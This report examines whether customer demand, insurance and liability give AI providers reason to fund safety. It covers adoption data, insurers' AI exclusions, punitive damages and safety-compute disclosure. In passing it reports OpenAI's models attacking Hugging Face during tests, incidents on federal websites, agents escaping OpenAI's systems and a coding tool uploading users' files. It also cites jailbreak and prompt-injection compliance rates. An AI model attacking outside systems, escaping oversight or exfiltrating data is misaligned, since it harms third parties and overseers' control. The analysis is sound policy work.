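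That caution could cost providers some sales, because an agent that has to wait for a person does less work. The same caution would not have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked during OpenAI's own tests.

Customers also had no obvious alternative. A business angry with OpenAI in July would have learned nine days later that Anthropic had found similar incidents. The number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to how safe it is. For its September report, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. A provider that searched nothing would have had nothing to disclose, so customers who left whichever company reported the most incidents would be penalizing companies for searching.

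Buyers did not cause the clearest changes in how the companies worked. OpenAI paused training twice, in July after the Hugging Face attack and in September after the incidents on federal websites. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI also brought in outside specialists, including the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI 2026). Large customers may have privately asked for some of these changes, but a threat of lost sales isn't needed to explain them.

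Investors sometimes react faster than customers. On 18 September, users discovered that ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had been packaging their files and uploading them to the cloud. The feature was initially on by default. Zhipu apologised, but its shares fell by more than 16% over the next three trading days, 张 reports, although changes to its fundraising plans and a worldwide fall in AI shares contributed. The incident harmed paying users, whose own code was uploaded. Even so, 张 found no public evidence that better safety has persuaded customers to renew with an AI company.

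### Cheap models with weaker safeguards

Businesses can also show how much they value safeguards by choosing a model with fewer of them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, and a skilled user can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

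In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. It tested resistance to prompt injection, where a failure usually hurts the buyer first. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on the leading American models it tested. CAISI also used a common jailbreak to ask for plainly harmful help, where most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

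CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to win, so it had some stake in the result. The models it tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as presentation.

CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but these include downloads by students, hobbyists and automated software, so they are weak evidence of what companies use. Ramp tracks payments to services that offer access to hundreds of models, many of them open-weight. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses using such a service rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June. By August it was 6.4% of AI-buying businesses, or 3.6% of all businesses.

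These services also sell access to closed models, so the count may include many customers who use no open-weight models at all. It also leaves out companies that download a model and run it on their own computers, since they don't pay these services, and there could be many such companies.

A business that cared nothing about safety would still have had good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's models, so low adoption doesn't by itself show that buyers care about safeguards. CAISI also found that the models were less capable, especially at software engineering, and that one American model did comparable work for about a third less money. Companies may also dislike depending on a Chinese supplier, or find it easier to buy from the provider they already use.

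Most businesses that use these services spend heavily on AI. In June the typical firm among them paid $248 per employee for AI, roughly 23 times the figure for a typical AI buyer, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp suggests that cheaper models let them do more with AI. For example, a company could use Claude to work on confidential contracts and a cheap model to sort its emails, paying for reliability only where a failure would cost it money.

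Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb uses several models and can set its own limits on what the agent does for guests. But it can't stop others from downloading Qwen and misusing it, and it has no commercial reason to try.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because it worried about data going to China and about propaganda. But since January, Microsoft had been selling access to a DeepSeek model, with its own safety checks, through its own cloud, where the model did not put Microsoft's data at risk.

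If the agent incidents had driven customers away from OpenAI and Anthropic, some would probably have tried open-weight models. But the share using open-weight model services rose by roughly 0.3 percentage points in August, about as fast as before.

### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety among the big AI companies and the largest share of American business customers in Ramp's data. Many people connect the two, and some evidence supports the connection. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Fortune that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. This is better evidence than a survey because these customers wanted a particular supplier and said why.

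Other customers gave different reasons. The design software company Figma had built many of its AI features with OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". IBM liked how Claude handled COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still depend on. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes, a benefit that would be hard for any safety feature to match.

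Spending data are consistent with this. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects customer service teams to favour cheaper and faster models, although a safer model might be worth more in customer service, where a rude or dishonest one would embarrass a company most.

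Anthropic's reputation for safety also can't by itself explain when its customers arrived. Its founders made safety their main selling point from the beginning, but fewer than 1% of businesses paid for its models in mid-2023, and only about 4% did in January 2025. Claude Code, its tool for programmers, came out the next month. The share was 19.5% by January 2026 and 34.4% in April, when Anthropic passed OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Both companies' shares then appear to have jumped by about seven points in a single month, probably because Ramp changed how it counts, so the later figures aren't comparable.

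Reliability may have become more valuable just as coding tools became popular, because letting an agent edit a company's software takes more trust than asking a chatbot to draft an email. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Fortune that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. For those customers, good performance is almost the same thing as safety in the narrow sense of following their instructions reliably. But that kind of trust would not make them pay for safeguards against biological attacks.

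Customers are also reluctant to pay much more for performance. Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market when Anthropic released it in June, and it cost roughly twice as much as OpenAI's best model. A month later, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp. If customers hesitate to pay double for a visibly better model, they are unlikely to pay double for a safer one that does the same work.

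SpaceXAI is now something close to a test of the safety explanation. Kharazian thinks it could be the next Anthropic because it is following a similar path, starting with a good coding tool and then adding a popular agent, but few companies have a worse public record on safety. It is still far behind, at 6.3% of businesses, and banks and hospitals may be much harder for it to win than software companies.

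## Can insurance and liability make buyers pay for risks they ignore?

Buyers ignore many AI risks because someone else bears the loss. Courts can change that by making companies pay for the harm they cause, and insurers can turn the prospect of a lawsuit into a yearly premium that is lower for careful companies. This can work well for small, frequent failures, but much less well for a failure that hits thousands of companies at once, and hardly at all for a catastrophe that would bankrupt whoever caused it.

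### From a ruling to a premium

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and then claimed the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

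In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

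The ruling made Air Canada, rather than Moffatt, pay for the wrong answer. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's, but Rivers' reasoning applies equally to newer ones. The remedy is weak because few people will spend 15 months pursuing C$650. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers in this way and only ten sued, the airline would pay about C$6,500 for C$650,000 of harm.

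Insurance can give buyers a stronger reason to reduce a risk when a large claim is likely enough to raise their premiums noticeably. Suppose a retailer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 million class action over its chatbot's mistakes. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $130,000 to cover that plus its own costs and profit. If a safeguard halves the chance of the lawsuit, the insurer can charge $65,000. The retailer might have ignored a lawsuit that will probably never come, but it has good reason to spend $40,000 on a safeguard that cuts its premium by $65,000.

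The insurer can also refuse to cover a retailer without the safeguard. It sees claims from many companies and loses money if it misjudges them, so it has the information and the motive to learn which safeguards work. That would help buyers who can't judge a model's safety themselves. Fortune (2025) describes earlier examples, such as the crash-test standards that car insurers developed and the electrical testing laboratories that grew out of the insurance industry.

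### Insurers are excluding AI

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI", and many American insurers are trying to end it.

Verisk, whose ISO arm writes standard wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could use them from January 2026. The main ones apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or causes "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

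| Verisk form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That covers almost any modern chatbot or coding tool. The broadest exclusion applies no matter how small a part the AI played. If a builder uses AI for only one estimate on a job, the insurer could still refuse a claim to which that estimate contributed (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

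Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The headline of his later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), is misleading because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

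By April, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W.R. Berkley had all filed to adopt Verisk's exclusions or their own versions, though some may not be using them. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG told regulators in 2025 it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it was seeking. Berkley has gone further than Verisk, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. A case like Moffatt's would more naturally fall under a professional policy than a general one, because the passenger lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

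*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were still spreading in November, through both general and professional policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that month that most companies had not bought separate AI policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit AI cover, while American ones concentrate on exclusions. In September the British insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, after its rival Beazley had introduced AI cover of its own (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

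An insurance exclusion for AI leaves the loss with the company that bought the model, which gives a large company another reason to want a safer one. But the exclusion doesn't reward a company for choosing a safer model, because the company loses the same cover however carefully the model was tested. If the company then goes bankrupt, an injured customer may get nothing.

Customers may be able to resist broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that such exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may charge extra to cover AI instead. Courts have not yet settled how far the exclusions reach, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over them.

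### What the new AI policies cover

A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re, a German company that also insures other insurers, has offered it since 2018. Typically, an AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the product is less accurate than promised.

Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, started with a similar idea. Its cover could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, according to the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*. Armilla now also covers lawsuits over an AI system's mistakes. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* includes an example like Moffatt's case on a larger scale, in which a retailer's chatbot promises refunds the retailer doesn't offer and customers bring a class action.

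The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up led by Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1. To get a certificate, a company needs written policies, technical controls and outside testers who attack its AI agent every quarter. The voice AI company ElevenLabs, the first to have insurance backed by the standard, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

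| Seller | What triggers payment | Limit | What the seller requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The product misses its guaranteed performance | Varies by contract | A review of the model's performance |
| Armilla | Claims over wrong answers, agents' mistakes, data leaks or damaged property | $25 million per company and $5 million per model | A technical review of each system |
| AIUC | A certified agent fails, for example by giving a customer wrong information | Up to $50 million, as announced in 2025 | 51 requirements, with outside attack tests every quarter |

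Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives the AIUC limit, and The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* (2026) gives the count of requirements.

These sellers are doing what insurers should do in theory. AIUC offers better terms to safer systems, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). An executive at Chaucer, one of the insurers behind Armilla, told the Financial Times that the company would turn down systems it thought too likely to break down. AIUC has a conflict of interest, since it wants to sell certificates as well as avoid claims. But a company that may have to pay for failures has a better reason to test properly than one that only sells certificates.

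The tests mostly concern failures buyers already worry about. Kvist says AIUC-1 addresses the risks that keep businesses from using agents widely, and lists hallucinations, unauthorised actions, data leaks and security weaknesses. Armilla's published list includes damage to other people's property but doesn't mention injuries to people. So the policies can make buyers take wronged customers more seriously, but they give providers little reason to prevent a biological attack. Even AIUC's $50 million would cover only 0.005% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

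Other insurers are more cautious. Mosaic, which insures some software that uses AI, refuses to cover large language models because it considers them "a black box". QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

### A thousand losses at once

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's faulty AI agent. He was much more worried about a failure at an AI provider that would cause a thousand losses at once.

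In an invented example, an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million if the customer's AI system fails badly, and each customer has a 1% chance of such a failure every year. If the failures are independent, about 100 customers will claim in a normal year, costing the insurer about $100 million. Fewer failures than expected among some customers will mostly offset extra failures among others, so claims will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500.

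Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone. Each customer still has a 1% chance of failure each year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

| | Failures are independent | All systems fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| A typical year | About $100 million | Nothing |
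| The worst 1% of years | Roughly $125 million or more | $10 billion |
| Premium per customer | About $13,000 | About $60,000 |

The premiums include $30 million a year for the insurer's expenses. When failures are independent, $130 million in premiums is nearly always enough. When failures happen together, the insurer needs $10 billion available at all times. If it collects $600 million in premiums, investors have to put up the other $9.4 billion, and they will want a return for risking it. A 5% annual return is $470 million. Adding the $100 million of expected claims and the $30 million of expenses brings the total to $600 million, or $60,000 per customer. That is more than four times the premium for independent failures, even though the chance of failure is the same.

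Real AI systems are somewhere in between, since two companies can use the same model for different work and with different safeguards. But the market is concentrated, with Anthropic and OpenAI each selling to more than 40% of the American businesses in Ramp's data.

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI is harder to insure because a hurricane comes from outside the insured companies and its damage rises with something measurable, such as wind speed. A faulty model update has no such measure, and it affects every insurer whose customers use the model. An insurer can also limit how many customers it has in Florida, but it may not know that a bank in London and a shop in Texas depend on the same model.

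Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread losses at the same time. The exclusion keeps Chubb solvent, but it also leaves Chubb no reason to offer a lower premium to a customer whose AI provider works hard to prevent such events.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

A court can't collect more than a company owns, as with the invented firm that had $1 billion of equity. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit on liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company owns *y* and spends *x* on safety, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of safety spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but if *h* is larger than *y*, the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, increasing it further gives the company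 no more reason to be careful.

Such a company also has little reason to buy full insurance. If it owns $1 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $3 billion of harm, insurance against the whole loss must cost at least $30 million a year. Without insurance, its owners expect to lose only $10 million a year, because bankruptcy leaves the victims to bear the rest of the loss. Paying the other $20 million would mainly protect the victims.

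Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that lawsuits don't work for the very worst outcomes, because nobody will be left to sue if AI wipes out humanity. A law meant to deter such outcomes therefore has to charge companies beforehand.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm it caused.

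Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The model also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss, such as an agent that spreads through a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage. To make the provider expect to pay $100 million a year for the larger risk, a court would have to charge it $10 billion for each near miss, on top of the $10 million for the hospital.

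That is 1,000 times the hospital's loss, and American law makes such awards difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. The Court was more flexible in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where it upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Even with that precedent, $10 billion for a $10 million accident would still be hard to win.

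The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the right award is $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Weil could reply that ignoring the risk treats it as zero, which is probably worse than either estimate. That's a good reply, but it doesn't help a jury choose between the experts.

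The effect on disclosure is more worrying. A $10 billion penalty for each near miss discovered would punish providers for searching their own records, much as customers punish disclosure when they leave whichever provider reports the most incidents. A law could reduce this danger by penalising concealment much more heavily than the near miss. Some catastrophes might also happen without an earlier near miss, in which case the provider would have paid nothing beforehand.

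A small developer couldn't pay $10 billion either, so Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. That would need further legal changes, because some states, including California and New York, generally don't let companies insure against such damages.

### Compulsory insurance and its limits

Requiring insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem. A company that owns $1 billion but must insure against $3 billion of harm has to pay for the whole risk every year or stop taking it. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms, which means a company pays even if it was careful. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, but someone harmed by an advanced model might find it much harder to show what its provider should have done differently. Weil,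 Pistillo and colleagues would consider lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

According to Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the company pays the same premium whatever it does and may become less careful, since the insurer will pay for accidents. Quarterly attack tests help an insurer judge whether an agent leaks data, but they are much less useful for judging whether a model might help with a biological attack or someday escape its developer's control.

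Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. If a law required $10 billion of insurance today, a provider could not get it from policies with limits of $25 million or $50 million, so the law would work as a ban. Some people would welcome a ban on the most dangerous models, but a legislature should probably make that decision itself, not leave it to insurers. A lower requirement would be easier to meet but would leave most of a catastrophic loss uncovered.

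Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more optimistic about ordinary failures. They think AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents, agrees on standards and learns to model large losses. Several of them work for AIUC or other insurance companies, which would profit from such a market. The paper concludes that other arrangements will be necessary for biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control. Possibilities include catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens; government backstops; special liability rules; and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers.

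### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power already has something like that mutual. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that.

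Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. Fear of stricter regulation and further damage to the industry's reputation probably mattered at least as much as the shared cost of accidents, but AI developers have those reasons to improve safety too.

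The Act also limits what the industry has to pay, so critics regard it as a subsidy. Japan chose unlimited liability for its operators, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost far more than the plant's owner, TEPCO, could pay. The government's estimate of the cost has passed 20 trillion yen. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012 and has advanced much of the money for compensation.

An AI pool would be harder to run than a nuclear one. Regulators know where every reactor is and who operates it, and a reactor can't be copied. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't find everyone who uses it, so the other members of the pool could have to pay for the actions of people none of them can monitor.

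## How much safety would profit alone fund, and who pays for the rest?

Even without lawsuits or insurers, a provider can earn money from safety, because a customer whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes will pay more to use the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) calculates that companies that cared only about profit would fund a good deal of protection against ordinary mistakes and none against harms that cost customers nothing. Providers do spend something on those harms, and the money has to come from people who want more than profit or from companies that the law compels to spend it.

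### A market with one provider

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with their customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes does something harmful, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then faces fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly.

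Both the provider and the agencies can make the chatbot safer by paying for safety data, meaning examples that train it to avoid such mistakes. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to pay for.
2. The provider bargains with each customer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each customer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The customers decide how much to produce, and compete for sales.

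The provider's data makes the model safer for every customer. Each example in a customer's own data is more useful to that customer than one of the provider's, because it comes from the customer's own work, but it doesn't help other customers.

If a customer's version of the model has had *N* examples' worth of safety training, each unit the customer sells costs it *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*. The first part, *a*, is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The second part is the cost of accidents that more training would prevent, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The customer adds data until *N* reaches a target:

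*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

- *b* is the accident cost per unit sold that the customer bears before any extra safety training.
- *β* is how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves the accidents.
- *A* is how much profit the customer loses for each $1 rise in its cost per unit.
- *λ* is the price of one example.

Suppose *β* is 1, *b* is $0.01, *A* is 1,000,000 and *λ* is $1. The target is then √10,000, or 100 examples. With 100 examples, accidents cost the customer $100. Another 100 examples would cost $100 and save only $50, so adding them would lose money.

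| Accident cost the customer bears per unit (*b*) | Customer's target |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 examples |
| $0.01 | 100 examples |
| $0.02 | 141 examples |
| $0.04 | 200 examples |

Doubling the accident cost that customers bear therefore raises the target by only about 41%, because each further example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The table also covers cases where strangers bear some of the harm. If accidents do $0.04 of harm per unit and the customer bears a quarter of it, the customer buys 100 examples. If it bore all the harm, it would buy 200, and accidents would be half as common.

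When *b* is zero, customers buy no safety data, and neither does the provider, because it has nobody to sell the extra safety to. This matches the rule that buyers pay to reduce a risk only when they bear the loss.

For accidents that do cost customers money, competition generally increases spending on safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency buys more safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. With ten agencies whose services are moderately similar, Tsoy's formulas give an industry profit-maximising target of 50 examples, half the 100 that the agencies choose. The target that maximises profits plus the benefit travellers get from the services is about 97, very close to the agencies' choice, though this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to travellers. But more competitors also reduce each agency's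 profit, which lowers the amount it will spend on safety.

### Why the provider spends too little

The provider's examples are more general, so each customer gets less from them. Suppose that *n* of the provider's examples help a customer as much as √*n* of its own (*ρ* = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), so 25 of the provider's do as much good as five of the customer's. Suppose also that there are ten customers, that data costs everyone the same, that customers pay by subscription, and that the provider and customers have equal bargaining power and so split the gains from each deal in half.

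The provider then chooses (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or 6.25 examples, where the first 0.5 is its bargaining power and the second is *ρ*. The best amount for the industry is (10 × 0.5)², or 25 examples. This leaves out bargaining power because it doesn't matter to the industry as a whole who gets the gains.

If the provider spent another dollar after reaching 6.25 examples, it would save each of the ten customers about 20 cents, or $2 in all. But the provider could recover only $1 of that in higher fees, so it stops there. Together, the customers would be willing to pay it to continue, but each bargains alone, after the provider has already decided how much to spend.

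| | What the provider chooses | What is best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 6.25 | 25 |
| What they are worth to each customer | 2.5 examples | 5 examples |
| Examples each customer adds | 97.5 | 95 |
| Total safety for each customer | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost to everyone | $980.25 | $974 |

(The provider's first example is free in these totals, because it represents the safety the model already had.)

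The customers fill the gap themselves, so the chatbots are equally safe either way. The only loss is $6.25, less than 1% of the total cost. Underinvestment would matter much more for problems that customers can't fix on their own. A travel agency can collect examples of conversations about cancelled bookings, but it can do little to stop the underlying model from helping someone plan a biological attack.

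Pricing also makes some difference. If customers paid by the token, as many do, the provider would buy only about 4.1 examples. Per-token fees discourage customers from using the model, so the provider earns less from each deal.

A provider with a very large business, however, could make money by doing nearly all the safety work for ordinary accidents. Every example it buys helps every customer, so buying more becomes worthwhile as the number of customers grows. With 1,000 customers and the other numbers unchanged, the provider would buy about 18,400 examples, worth about 136 to each customer. That is more than the customers' own target, so they would add nothing.

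If customers switched to a free, open-weight model that nobody was improving on their behalf, each would have to pay for all its own safety data, and Tsoy finds that total safety would generally be lower. Competition between providers, by contrast, mostly reduces fees, at least if customers find it hard to switch.

### What rules would do

In Tsoy's model, a law that requires customers to meet a minimum level of safety has no effect if that minimum is below the level they would choose anyway. A minimum above that level makes the chatbots safer but reduces profits, and a very high one could lead customers to give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

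A rule that applies only to the provider can do little to improve safety. In the example with ten customers, requiring the provider to buy 25 examples instead of 6.25 would save the industry a little money, but the customers would cut back on their own data and the chatbots would be no safer. The law would make them safer only if it required more than 10,000 examples, because the square root of 10,000 is the 100 that customers already want.

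*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no rule. This may be because the first company does less safety work once it knows that the law will make the second do some, and the second then does only what the law requires. Stronger rules on both companies can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its share.

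Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. Both results come from theoretical models rather than observations of real companies, so a legislature shouldn't assume that weak rules will backfire or that they will be harmless. In both models, a rule's effect depends on which company it applies to.

If a court makes the provider liable for a cost that customers already bear, Tsoy finds that the provider raises its fees and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. Making companies liable for harm that nobody paid for before usually increases safety, if safety data can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the new cost mainly shrinks the business, leaving less to spend on safety.

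All these results concern ordinary accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks because the model assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data grows. Researchers can measure that decline for rude or mistaken answers, but nobody has done so for biological attacks or loss of control. The main calculations also leave out direct harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds it in an appendix, the best amount of safety spending can go up or down. It can go down because companies sell more when their chatbots are safer, and more sales bring more of the accidents that data can't prevent.

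### What Anthropic spends

Providers publish very little about how much they spend on dangers that their customers don't pay to reduce.

The best figure comes from Anthropic, which put about 6% of its AI research and development computing into safety research between 13 and 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Counting only the research that AI systems did themselves, the share was about 12%. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

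Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because it excludes work that improved a model's abilities and safety together, as well as the computing used to run its safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. Excluding work that improved both makes the figure more useful here, because customers will pay for work that also makes a model more capable. The remaining work is closer to the safety research that needs another source of money, although part of it, such as research on resisting jailbreaks, still has commercial value.

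The 6% covers a single week, and starting or finishing a large training run could change it a lot. It also counts only computing. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so a team of 100 safety researchers might use very little and still cost a great deal in salaries. Human review is limited too. Each week Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of work by the company's own agents for further checks, and people review only about 50 of them.

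*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to make such figures comparable. Companies would record what they used each chip for and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that significantly improves a model's abilities would count as capabilities research, to stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety. Companies would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those they had not counted as capabilities research.

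Their example of a disclosure shows how small the safety share could look beside everything else a provider does:

| Use of computing power in the invented example | Share |
|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Unused | 7% |
| Research that doesn't make models more capable | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |

In this example, the fourth row is about 6% of all research computing, the same as Anthropic's share. The two may not be exactly comparable, since research that doesn't make models more capable could include work unrelated to safety. The classifiers use an equal amount of computing, so leaving them out, as Anthropic did, could hide half of what a provider does for safety.

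### OpenAI's promise and other comparisons

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI later had ten times as much computing power, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. No customer could demand that OpenAI keep the promise, and in May 2024 the company dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get enough.

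OpenAI now also spends compute on safety monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the overhead in August, when it paused some training. The 20% is substantial, but it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which measures research and leaves out much of the spending on monitoring. The monitoring also has a clear commercial purpose, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI's systems can embarrass the company and damage its computers.

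Company accounts show little about how much AI developers spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as far as it could. Its categories are computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate line for safety. 张 points out that companies include safety spending in their research budgets, and argues that investors can't value it until companies report it separately.

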